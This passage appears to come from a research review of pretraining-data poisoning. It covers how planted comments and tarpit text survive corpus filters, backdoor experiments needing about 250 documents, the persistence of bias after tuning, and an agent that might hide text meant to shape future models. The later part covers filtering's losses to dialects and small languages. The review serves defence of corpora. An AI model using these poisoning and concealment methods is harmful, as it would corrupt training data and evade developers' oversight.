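Even then, about 1.5% of the documents in the corpus would contain a planted comment, rather than 0.13%, because filtering removes most crawled pages. Dolma 3's rules and language filter keep 15% of crawled pages, and dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of those leaves about 9%, if duplicates are ignored. For every 1,000 crawled pages, the corpus would contain 90 documents, 1.34 of them with a planted comment. If the average page has 750 words and a comment has 37.5, planted text would make up only about 0.07% of the words in the corpus. The share of words matters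 most for comparison with training experiments, because those usually measure planted text as a share of tokens.

### Poisoned text already in Common Crawl

Some people already publish text to obstruct AI developers, so researchers can study real attacks as well as simulated ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 3,312 actions against AI in posts from 25 Reddit communities, including 151 cases of data poisoning and 64 of crawler tarpits, which serve crawlers endless generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth. Poison Fountain, the main poisoning service in the study, generates new text and code with deliberate errors for every request, and website owners can forward suspected crawlers to it. Three researchers checked 322 samples of its output and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68%.

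Common Crawl had stored output from three of the eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. In six crawls from the first half of 2026, the team found 704 captures of 564 distinct documents. Only 14 of these documents were from Poison Fountain. Most came from a maze run with Nepenthes, a tarpit whose pages imitate the word patterns of real prose but make no overall sense. A blogger's home-made tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication would reduce its 179 captures to 55 documents.

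Not every page in Common Crawl reaches a pretraining corpus, so the team searched FineWeb, which Hugging Face had extended to crawls from June 2025. Two of the 2025 crawls held 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze, and the team found one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. When the team rebuilt FineWeb's pipeline and ran the archived maze pages through it, 3.0% passed, which predicts 1.1 pages out of 36. One page is thin evidence, but such checks of simulated filtering against a released corpus are rare. Nepenthes is a tarpit, built mainly to waste crawlers' resources, so the page is closer to junk than to an attempt to change a model.

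The team also put the tools' text through rebuilt versions of three pipelines.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine (a tarpit that serves titles and links) | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

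Two pipelines passed a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of the raw crawl, partly because only 28% of the raw pages were in English. The DCLM pipeline passed only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but it rejected almost everything, passing only 0.2% of raw pages and 1.2% of pages already in FineWeb. DCLM's classifier on its own scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

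Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, so real documentation is the fairest comparison. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of the poisoned documentation and 0.3% of the real documentation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* attributes the removals to the format of documentation and finds that no pipeline removed text for its errors. A pipeline used for program code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. Among the audited samples of poisoned code, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. These code figures assume that someone uploads the code to a public repository, where the pipeline gets its material.

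The researchers also took three published poisoning attacks and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. The poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in some tests the poisoned versions passed more often. Asking a language model to look for errors didn't solve the problem either. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a Poison Fountain sample was defective (kappa of 0.92), but six language models agreed with the human labels at kappas between 0.16 and 0.57.

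### A poison that a classifier caught

Strange-looking text is less likely to survive filtering. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) set out to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data. They used an optimisation program to produce passages that would teach a model a secret reply to a secret prompt. The full secret appeared nowhere in the passages, so a builder who searched the corpus for it would find nothing. The method worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and it did not noticeably change their benchmark scores.

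But the passages are jumbles of unrelated words, and one of NVIDIA's quality classifiers rated all of them low quality when the researchers ran it over the poisoned dataset. They conclude that their poisons are easy to filter, and that stealthier ones might follow. Their method also assumes that the owner knows the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens.

They propose a perplexity filter as another defence, but they report that the jumbled passages have an average perplexity of only 8.6 under Llama 3.2 8B. That would make the passages about as predictable as a chatbot's prose, so a filter with only an upper limit would keep them. The figure may be the natural logarithm of the perplexity, in which case the real value would be about 5,400 and almost any perplexity filter would remove the passages.

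Quality classifiers score text on how it reads, so they can remove optimised gibberish and tarpit pages made of links. They are much less useful against fluent documentation that contains a wrong fact, or a polite comment in favour of one company. The low survival rates for odd-looking poisons are therefore little evidence that filtering would stop an adversary whose text reads normally.

### About 250 documents

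Whether a survival rate of 4% is tolerable depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model. Researchers used to express this as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer because an adversary would have to plant more text to reach the same share of a larger corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here,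 the behaviour was to write gibberish.

The backdoor did not take hold with 100 planted documents, but it did with 250. This was true for models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was the rise in the perplexity of the model's output after the trigger. A rise of 50 counted as noticeable damage, and the rises exceeded 200. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

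The researchers then tried a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger, starting from a version saved halfway through its training. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the planted examples had been spread through the data.

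One likely reason the share of planted text matters so little is that the trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so adding a billion ordinary documents gives the model little that contradicts what it learned about the phrase. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. But they tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They call the existing evidence on this inconclusive.

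#### The recall a filter needs

If 250 planted documents are enough for an attack to succeed, a filter has to leave fewer than 250, however many the adversary planted. With n planted documents, the filter needs recall above 1 − 250/n, which is 97.5% for 10,000 documents. Open Pangram's 72.5% recall on fully machine-written English would leave 2,750 of those 10,000, eleven times the number needed for the attack. A planted comment is harder to catch because the detector would score it together with the article above it.

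Ordinary filters remove some planted text by accident. At the 4% survival rate implied by Graf and colleagues' figures, about 394 of 10,000 comments placed on real pages would remain before any special defence. The table gives the further recall a builder would need to leave fewer than 250 comments.

| Comments placed on pages | Left after ordinary filters | Further recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 | None |
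| 10,000 | 394 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3,940 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 39,400 | 99.4% |

An adversary who tried random pages would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments through, and only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million attempts, to allow for a lower chance of success, and consider this within reach of automated commenting.

Applying the 250 threshold to comments is a stretch, though. The planted documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the number of planted tokens is what counts, it would take about 8,400 comments to match 250 of those documents, and the ordinary filters alone would then be enough against 100,000 comments. Neither team tested whether documents or tokens are the right measure. Dolma 3 also includes its best-scoring pages up to seven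 times, and it is unknown whether a planted page among them would count once or up to seven times towards the threshold.

### What remains after instruction tuning

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, and this later training can remove some of what a model learned earlier. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted text. They tested four effects separately: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger, answering harmful requests after a trigger, and showing a general bias in comparisons, such as between HP and Epson printers.

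The team then tuned the models in two stages, supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) and direct preference optimisation (learning to favour the better of two answers). Three of the four effects were still measurable afterwards. Poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger for up to 100% of prompts, and their output without it was indistinguishable from a clean model's. The bias persisted for products and factual claims, such as which of two rivers is longer. Harmful compliance did not persist. The trigger for it often made models produce broken text, but a safety classifier detected no consistent rise in unsafe answers.

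The gibberish effect also persisted when the planted share was only 0.001%, or a million tokens in 100 billion. That result agrees with the later work on 250 documents, but the other three effects were tested only at 0.1%. To show that an adversary could reach 0.1%, the team calculated that timed edits to Wikipedia could supply 0.27% of an earlier open corpus. The calculation relied on Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how many articles an adversary could alter, a number they expect real defences to reduce.

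#### Company preferences in larger models

Graf and colleagues repeated the bias experiment with comments like the ones in their survival study. They wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs of rival companies, using 40 of each set for training and 20 for testing. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, close to no preference. The table gives the increase over the clean models' score in percentage points.

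| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a planted share of 0.1%, the shift was 18 to 21 points at every model size. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data removed most of it, leaving about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test sentences per company pair, shifts of one or two points may be noise. Making the planted text look less like a chat transcript hardly changed the effect before tuning, so a filter that deletes pasted chat transcripts would not be a full defence. At 1.3 billion parameters, though, the plainest version of the text had no effect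 left after tuning.

The shifts before tuning also suggest that the number of planted tokens may matter more than their share, for opinions as well as for backdoors. The 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, of which 0.01%, or 260,000, were planted, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on nearly the same number of planted tokens, 284,000, at a tenth of the share, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. Most of the table follows this pattern. Graf and colleagues don't analyse the results this way, and the comparison is inconclusive because larger models may also learn more from each example.

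The difference is large at the scale of a commercial model. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% is 50 million tokens, or about a million surviving comments. Matching the 284,000 tokens that affected the 709-million-parameter model would take fewer than 6,000 comments. The larger number seems more plausible to me for a comparison of Boeing with Airbus than for a made-up trigger phrase, because a clean corpus already contains thousands of real articles on the comparison that can contradict the planted ones. For subjects that few people write about, the smaller number may be closer. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text on the web to be more exposed, because planted text can more easily make up a large part of that text.

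The two studies disagree about whether a planted opinion survives tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a bias that lasted through two stages of tuning, in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained. The studies used different tuning data, and the earlier one used 100 comparison pairs and the later one three. Neither group tried the other's recipe. A builder shouldn't rely on tuning to remove a planted opinion until somebody has tested both recipes on the same large model.

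These experiments all measure what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) instead examines whether planted web text can make an agent carry out a chosen action even after all later stages of training. That would be more serious than a biased answer about printers, because an agent can run programs and send messages before anyone reads its output.

### Traits carried by faithful paraphrases

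An adversary's text might influence a model even if its meaning has nothing to do with the adversary's aim. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They instructed it to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, without changing the meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the team discarded any that contained words related to dolphins or scored 0.95 or less.

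The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. It chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and three points for elephants and wolves. For owls, it was not statistically significant.

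They also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The copy trained on these paraphrases still preferred dolphins, by 18.1 points. A check with another model found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases had softened or reversed the insults, too few to easily explain the result. A filter that judges a page by its meaning could not remove such text, because only the choice of words differs. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training text came from and testing the model that produced it, but neither is easy for anonymous web pages.

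The result probably matters much less for a web crawl than for a company that trains a model on its own model's output. Fine-tuning consisted of ten passes over the teacher's paraphrases alone, whereas planted pages would be scattered among billions of others. Teacher and student were also the same model. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transmission between different models as mixed, and the study they cite that found it used text that still contained associations with the trait. A model in pretraining starts from random weights, so if the effect needs a shared starting point, web text could not transmit it this way.

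### Text from an agent with its own aims

None of these cases involved text that an AI agent wrote to serve its own aims. Graf and colleagues wrote their company comparisons by hand, and Souly and colleagues assembled their documents from public-domain text and random tokens. People run Poison Fountain and the tarpits. GPT-4.1 nano had a preference of sorts in the dolphin experiment, but the researchers had given it that preference and told it that its views were irrelevant to the task.

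The filtering results still apply to agents, because a comment from an agent is as likely to get through the filters as an identical one from a marketing firm. Agents would also face the same account requirements and site protections as other automated posters.

The training results carry over less well to an agent that wants later models to share its values or resist being corrected. The tested effects were gibberish, a switch to German, repeating the prompt, unsafe answers and a preference between two named things. Such an agent would want a much broader change, with no trigger phrase to attach it to. The nearest evidence is the experiments on company preferences, where the effect mostly disappeared after tuning in one study and lasted in the other. We can't estimate from these how many documents would change a model's general character.

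The documented cases of agents writing on the open web don't show that agents have tried to plant text in a training corpus. Willison's account of about 13,000 agent edits to a German wiki in a week shows how quickly agents can fill an unattended site, but not whether any of the edits were meant for a training corpus. The agents on Moltbook and in the *Mind Viruses* experiments were writing for one another.

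Builders may also find an agent's campaign harder to trace. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues located Poison Fountain and the tarpits because users had posted the addresses on Reddit, and a builder could add those addresses to a blocklist. An agent with a reason to hide would not announce its addresses. If an agent wrote openly to its successors, with phrases such as "to any future model reading this", a simple text search of a public corpus would find the pages, though it would also return a lot of science fiction. The search would miss an agent that pursued the same aim through ordinary articles.

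## What filtering costs in human writing and diversity

Ordinary filters remove most planted comments mainly by removing most pages, so they also remove human writing. Some groups of writers lose a much larger share of their pages than others.

### How much text each filter keeps

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives retention rates for five filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's archives up to the end of 2022. Each filter ran on the whole sample, so the rates don't depend on the order of the filters.

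| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English language filter | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Limit on repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

Of the three single filters, the English filter removes the most text, much of it presumably good writing in other languages. The filters also overlap. If the three removed pages independently, together they would keep about 6% of the tokens, but RefinedWeb's rules, which include all three and several more, keep 13%.

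At full scale, DCLM's pipeline kept 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. The rate is higher in the sample, probably because a small random sample contains few copies of the same page, so deduplication removes less.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

The researchers then tested whether a model needs these filters. They trained models with 15 million or more parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as each run required. They measured how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. These test sets are all curated, which should favour the filtered versions.

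At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw sample never caught up with those trained on the four more loosely filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens (about 150 passes over the sample). From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the raw sample overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. A one-billion-parameter model trained on raw data had the lowest loss overall.

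A likely reason is that models have to repeat a small filtered set many times. The DCLM version of the sample had only 14 million tokens, so a model training on 10 billion would repeat it about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the raw sample. To test whether scarcity alone explained the result, the researchers increased the DCLM version to 100 million tokens, about seven times its original size. Large models still did better on the raw sample after enough training.

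The researchers also deliberately added junk text, some made of random strings of letters and some made by shuffling the words in other crawled pages. Small models got worse, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages eventually helped, except at the largest dose, with eight times as much junk as real text, where the model had not caught up by the end of the experiment. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", so a large model can learn something from it.

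#### A crossover at 10³⁰ operations

The raw crawl's advantage takes longer to appear as the pool grows. With the one-billion-parameter model, raw data beat RefinedWeb's selection after roughly one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never did on the largest pool.

The researchers extend the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool and predict a crossover at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 1/2,000 of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They count 6 operations per parameter per training token, so at 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters that read the whole pool some 42 times. The estimate also extrapolates from a trend measured on at most 10 billion tokens to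 a pool 24,000 times larger, and it compares the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb. No such estimate exists for the much stricter DCLM selection.

Below that level of compute, filtering produces better models. At low budgets, the raw sample was the worst of the six datasets. A developer who trains on 5 trillion tokens can use only about 2% of DCLM-Pool and must leave out the other 98% with or without a filter. A random 2% would represent the crawl's writers more evenly, but it would produce a weaker model.

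#### False text that reads well

The experiments give little guidance on machine-written or planted text. DCLM-Pool contains little chatbot output, and the researchers say it is unclear whether more of it would do harm. They also expect that a large model would learn false claims from well-written text, such as many pages placing Copenhagen in France.

They argue that such pages are rare in the crawl. For four subjects from the MMLU exam, they searched the crawl for documents on the same topics as the questions and had GPT-5 mini label each one. On average, at least ten times as many documents per question supported the right answer as contradicted it. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 and 0.14. These figures come from a web where few people were trying to mislead models.

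A simple model in the paper's appendix treats a large model's answer as a vote among similar training documents. Under this model, filtering helps only if it keeps right documents more often than wrong ones. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of real technical documentation and 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text. If a filter with those rates ran over 10,000 documents about some software, 9,000 of them right, it would leave 27 right ones and 130 wrong ones. That case is extreme, but deleting most of the honest pages on a subject makes the remaining dishonest ones more influential.

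### Word lists

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without its rule that removes any page containing a listed obscenity. The rule cut the number of documents by 7.6%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule is most likely to remove reports, stories and long discussions.

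When 100,000 of the deleted documents were grouped by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

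Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a model built from 60 million tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect | Documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

They recommend against using word lists on web crawls at all, partly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and to whom.

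Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran C4's word list, a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The slur list flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about people who are not transgender (5.7%).

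These rates are high because they come from a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which groups' mentions a filter flags more often, but not what share of all mentions it would remove from a crawl.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. For example, the toxicity classifier for the first Dolma corpus had flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart. The students would also have deleted some sentences that the filters passed, including an advert for cannabis sweets. The 88.5% isn't an error rate for a whole corpus, because two annotators can't represent every reader and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The result is broadly consistent with a wider survey. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025)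 reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data.

### A small average loss and a large loss for one group

The loss of 7.6% of C4's documents looks modest, and nothing in that number suggests that one dialect lost 42%. If a group writes a share s of the pages, and a filter removes a fraction g of its pages and h of everyone else's, the average loss is

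s × g + (1 − s) × h

Suppose a corpus contains a million human-written pages, 20,000 of them by speakers of a regional dialect. A filter removes 5,000 of the dialect pages and 5,000 of the other 980,000.

| | Pages before | Pages removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The builder sees a 1% loss of human writing, but dialect speakers have lost a quarter of theirs, and their share of the corpus falls from 2% to 1.5%. Four such filters applied independently in sequence would leave 32% of the dialect pages and 98% of the others. The total loss would be only 3.3%, but the dialect's share would fall to about 0.65%.

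A filter that removes 1% of a corpus could delete every page by a group that wrote 1% of it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counted 447,032 African American English documents in C4 as it stood before word-list filtering, or 0.11% of the total. Deleting all of them would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall loss, which a builder who tracks only the overall retention rate would not notice.

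To measure the loss for each group, researchers need to know who wrote each page. The crawl doesn't record this, so they infer it from the text, from what site owners write about themselves, or from where an author lives.

### Quality scores and the writer's background

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched each school to census data for its area. They then scored the articles with a rebuilt version of the quality classifier from GPT-3's pipeline. OpenAI had trained the original to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary crawled text.

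Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, even after adjusting for the other factors. Each effect was small. The average score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, doubling of house prices, or fourfold increase in school size. But these advantages often go together. The regression predicts a gap of about 10 points between two schools if one has four times as many pupils, is in a county that is 70 points more urban, and is in an area with 34 points more graduates and four times the house prices.

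Background explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The classifier also didn't measure several things that people usually mean by quality. Its scores didn't differ significantly between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. On 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the examiners' marks barely predicted the classifier's scores (a correlation of 0.12). The essay question was a better predictor, and answers to a question about advertising scored far above answers to any other.

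GPT-3's filter dates from 2020, and newer classifiers, which have subject preferences of their own, may rank the same articles differently.

#### What site owners say about themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. It extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten common filters over another page from the same site. The table gives the lowest and highest removal rates under Gopher's rules for length, symbols, stop words and repetition.

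| | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the site | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Owner's occupation or role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

People who communicate mainly in pictures lose the most to filtering, because their pages contain product names and captions rather than sentences. Rules that remove keyword spam cannot distinguish it from a jeweller's catalogue.

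Quality classifiers produced larger gaps between occupations. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages when it was set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. It kept 38% of news correspondents' pages when it was set to keep only the highest-scoring tenth. All the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

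Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score better than individuals, since they can afford editors, but nearly every filter removed more of the organisations' pages. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The researchers also note that removal isn't always a loss to the writer, because some people would prefer that nobody trained a model on their work.

#### African American English in newer corpora

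Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in twelve open corpora, using the same tweet-based classifier as Dodge and colleagues. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2, which is lightly filtered, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. On web pages from RedPajama-V2, 13 of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested gave African American English lower average scores than mainstream white English.

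Their own checks weaken the evidence. Three linguistically trained native speakers of the dialect read a sample of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the classifier was least certain, but in only 23% of those where it was most certain. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Part of the measured loss, including some of the 42% in the study by Dodge and colleagues, may therefore be spam that any corpus builder would want to remove. The pages in the 16-filter comparison came from the classifier's high-certainty range. They were also shorter on average than the mainstream pages, which lowers the score on many filters.

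The native speakers also judged that 51% of the documents in the finished C4 that contained features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the classifier labelled as African American English overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Relaxing a filter would therefore bring back more of the dialect, but not necessarily the way most of its speakers talk. Transcripts of real conversations scored higher than both tweets and lyrics on 11 of the 16 filters, but such transcripts are rare on the web. For this group, finding better sources might help more than adjusting thresholds.

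### English from other countries, and smaller languages

Language filters meant to keep English can also remove it. C4 included only pages that a language-identification program rated at least 99% likely to be English. Lucy and colleagues tested four such programs and found that all four gave pages from Asia lower English scores, even after adjusting for subject and length. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Sometimes the programs misidentified the names of local people, places and products as another language. Other pages really were in two languages, such as a Taiwanese manufacturer's page with each paragraph in English and Chinese. Because the filter scores the whole page, it removes the English paragraphs along with the Chinese ones.

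AI-text detectors can add to this loss. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers, but rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Most of the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to be more predictable because they use a smaller range of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell sharply.

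That study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested early detectors on short essays. "Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" (2024) reported that its method was equally accurate on learners' essays before and after grammar correction.

Visokay and colleagues' tests on old crawls are a better guide for web pages. In those tests, Open Pangram wrongly flagged human-written pages that mix English with another language at a rate of 285 per 1,000. A builder who filtered with it would lose that share of bilingual pages, on top of those the English filter had already removed. Pangram's commercial model made almost no such mistakes, so better detectors can avoid most of this additional loss.

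An English filtering pipeline doesn't work unchanged on other languages. Gopher's filter requires a page to contain at least two of eight English stop words, which a Finnish page almost never does. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole sentence as one word and delete the page because its average word length exceeds ten characters. FineWeb2, Hugging Face's corpus of more than 1,000 languages, therefore adapts the word-splitting, stop words and thresholds to each language.

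Strict selection also harms small languages more. If a language has a billion tokens in the crawl and the builder keeps 2.1% of them, as DCLM's pipeline did with its sample, 21 million tokens remain, far too few to train a capable model. The same rate would still leave trillions of tokens in English. Builders of small-language corpora therefore have good reason to filter loosely, even though they are more exposed to planted text.

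### Marks that filtering leaves on a corpus

Corpora built from the same crawl archive can differ enough after filtering for a model to tell them apart. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model to identify whether a text came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, all of which had gone through language filters, rule-based filters and deduplication. The model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached about 88%, while two machine learning researchers who sorted 100 texts by hand averaged 63%.

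Mansour and Heckel then removed possible clues one at a time. Stripping out line breaks, lists and other formatting reduced accuracy on C4 and FineWeb from 87% to 72%. A program given only word frequencies still reached 63%. When GPT-4o mini reworded every text, with instructions to avoid formatting, the model's accuracy fell to 66%. The corpora therefore differ in layout, vocabulary and subject, and no single difference accounts for the result.

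Some of these marks are unrelated to whose writing survives filtering. DCLM's extraction program often inserts line breaks between sentences, which makes DCLM's text easy to recognise. C4 comes from a single crawl and FineWeb from many, so dates and current events could identify C4's text. Others come directly from selection, such as the large amount of scientific and educational text in FineWeb-Edu.

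The marks of these corpora also appear in text written by models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel had models pretrained on DCLM's corpus, RefinedWeb or FineWeb-Edu generate text freely. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the source of the generated text 89.15% of the time, almost the same as its 89.76% on the corpora themselves. A builder's choices about layout and selection are therefore still detectable in what a pretrained model writes before any instruction tuning.

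Differences between corpora also give writers some protection. Quality classifiers often disagree, so a home inspector's page that one developer's classifier rejects may be kept by another's. This protection weakens if developers converge on the same public corpus or classifier. It doesn't help pages that every pipeline rejects, such as a bilingual shop's catalogue that fails both the English filter and the rules on sentences.

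## Deleting, down-weighting, labelling or rewriting suspect text

Deleting a suspect page may throw away legitimate text, such as a jeweller's catalogue or a page in a regional dialect, while keeping it may let harmful text into training. How sure a corpus builder should be before deleting a page depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When deletion is worth it

Let p be the probability that a page is unwanted, h the cost of losing a human page and m the cost of keeping an unwanted one. Deleting the page has an expected cost of (1 − p) × h, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × m. Deletion is therefore cheaper if

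p × m > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + m)

If h is 1 and m is 0.2, the builder should delete only pages that are at least 83% likely to be unwanted (1/1.2). If m is 20, the threshold drops to about 5% (1/21).

A low m suits ordinary machine-written text, because models have trained well on mixtures that contain a lot of it. The scaling tests in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that m rises when compute is scarce, because a developer that can train on only a small part of the crawl has to leave out a better page for each weak one it keeps.

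Planted text calls for a much higher m than machine-written text, so one threshold can't work for both. If a third of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, a page with no evidence either way has a 33% chance of being machine-written, and a builder who deletes every page with at least a 5% chance would delete nearly everything. A threshold of 83% avoids this but lets through most planted pages that a person wrote.

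The builder needs a separate probability for each kind of text. If a page has a probability o of being ordinary machine text and a of being planted, with costs m_o and m_a, the builder should delete it if

o × m_o + a × m_a > (1 − o − a) × h

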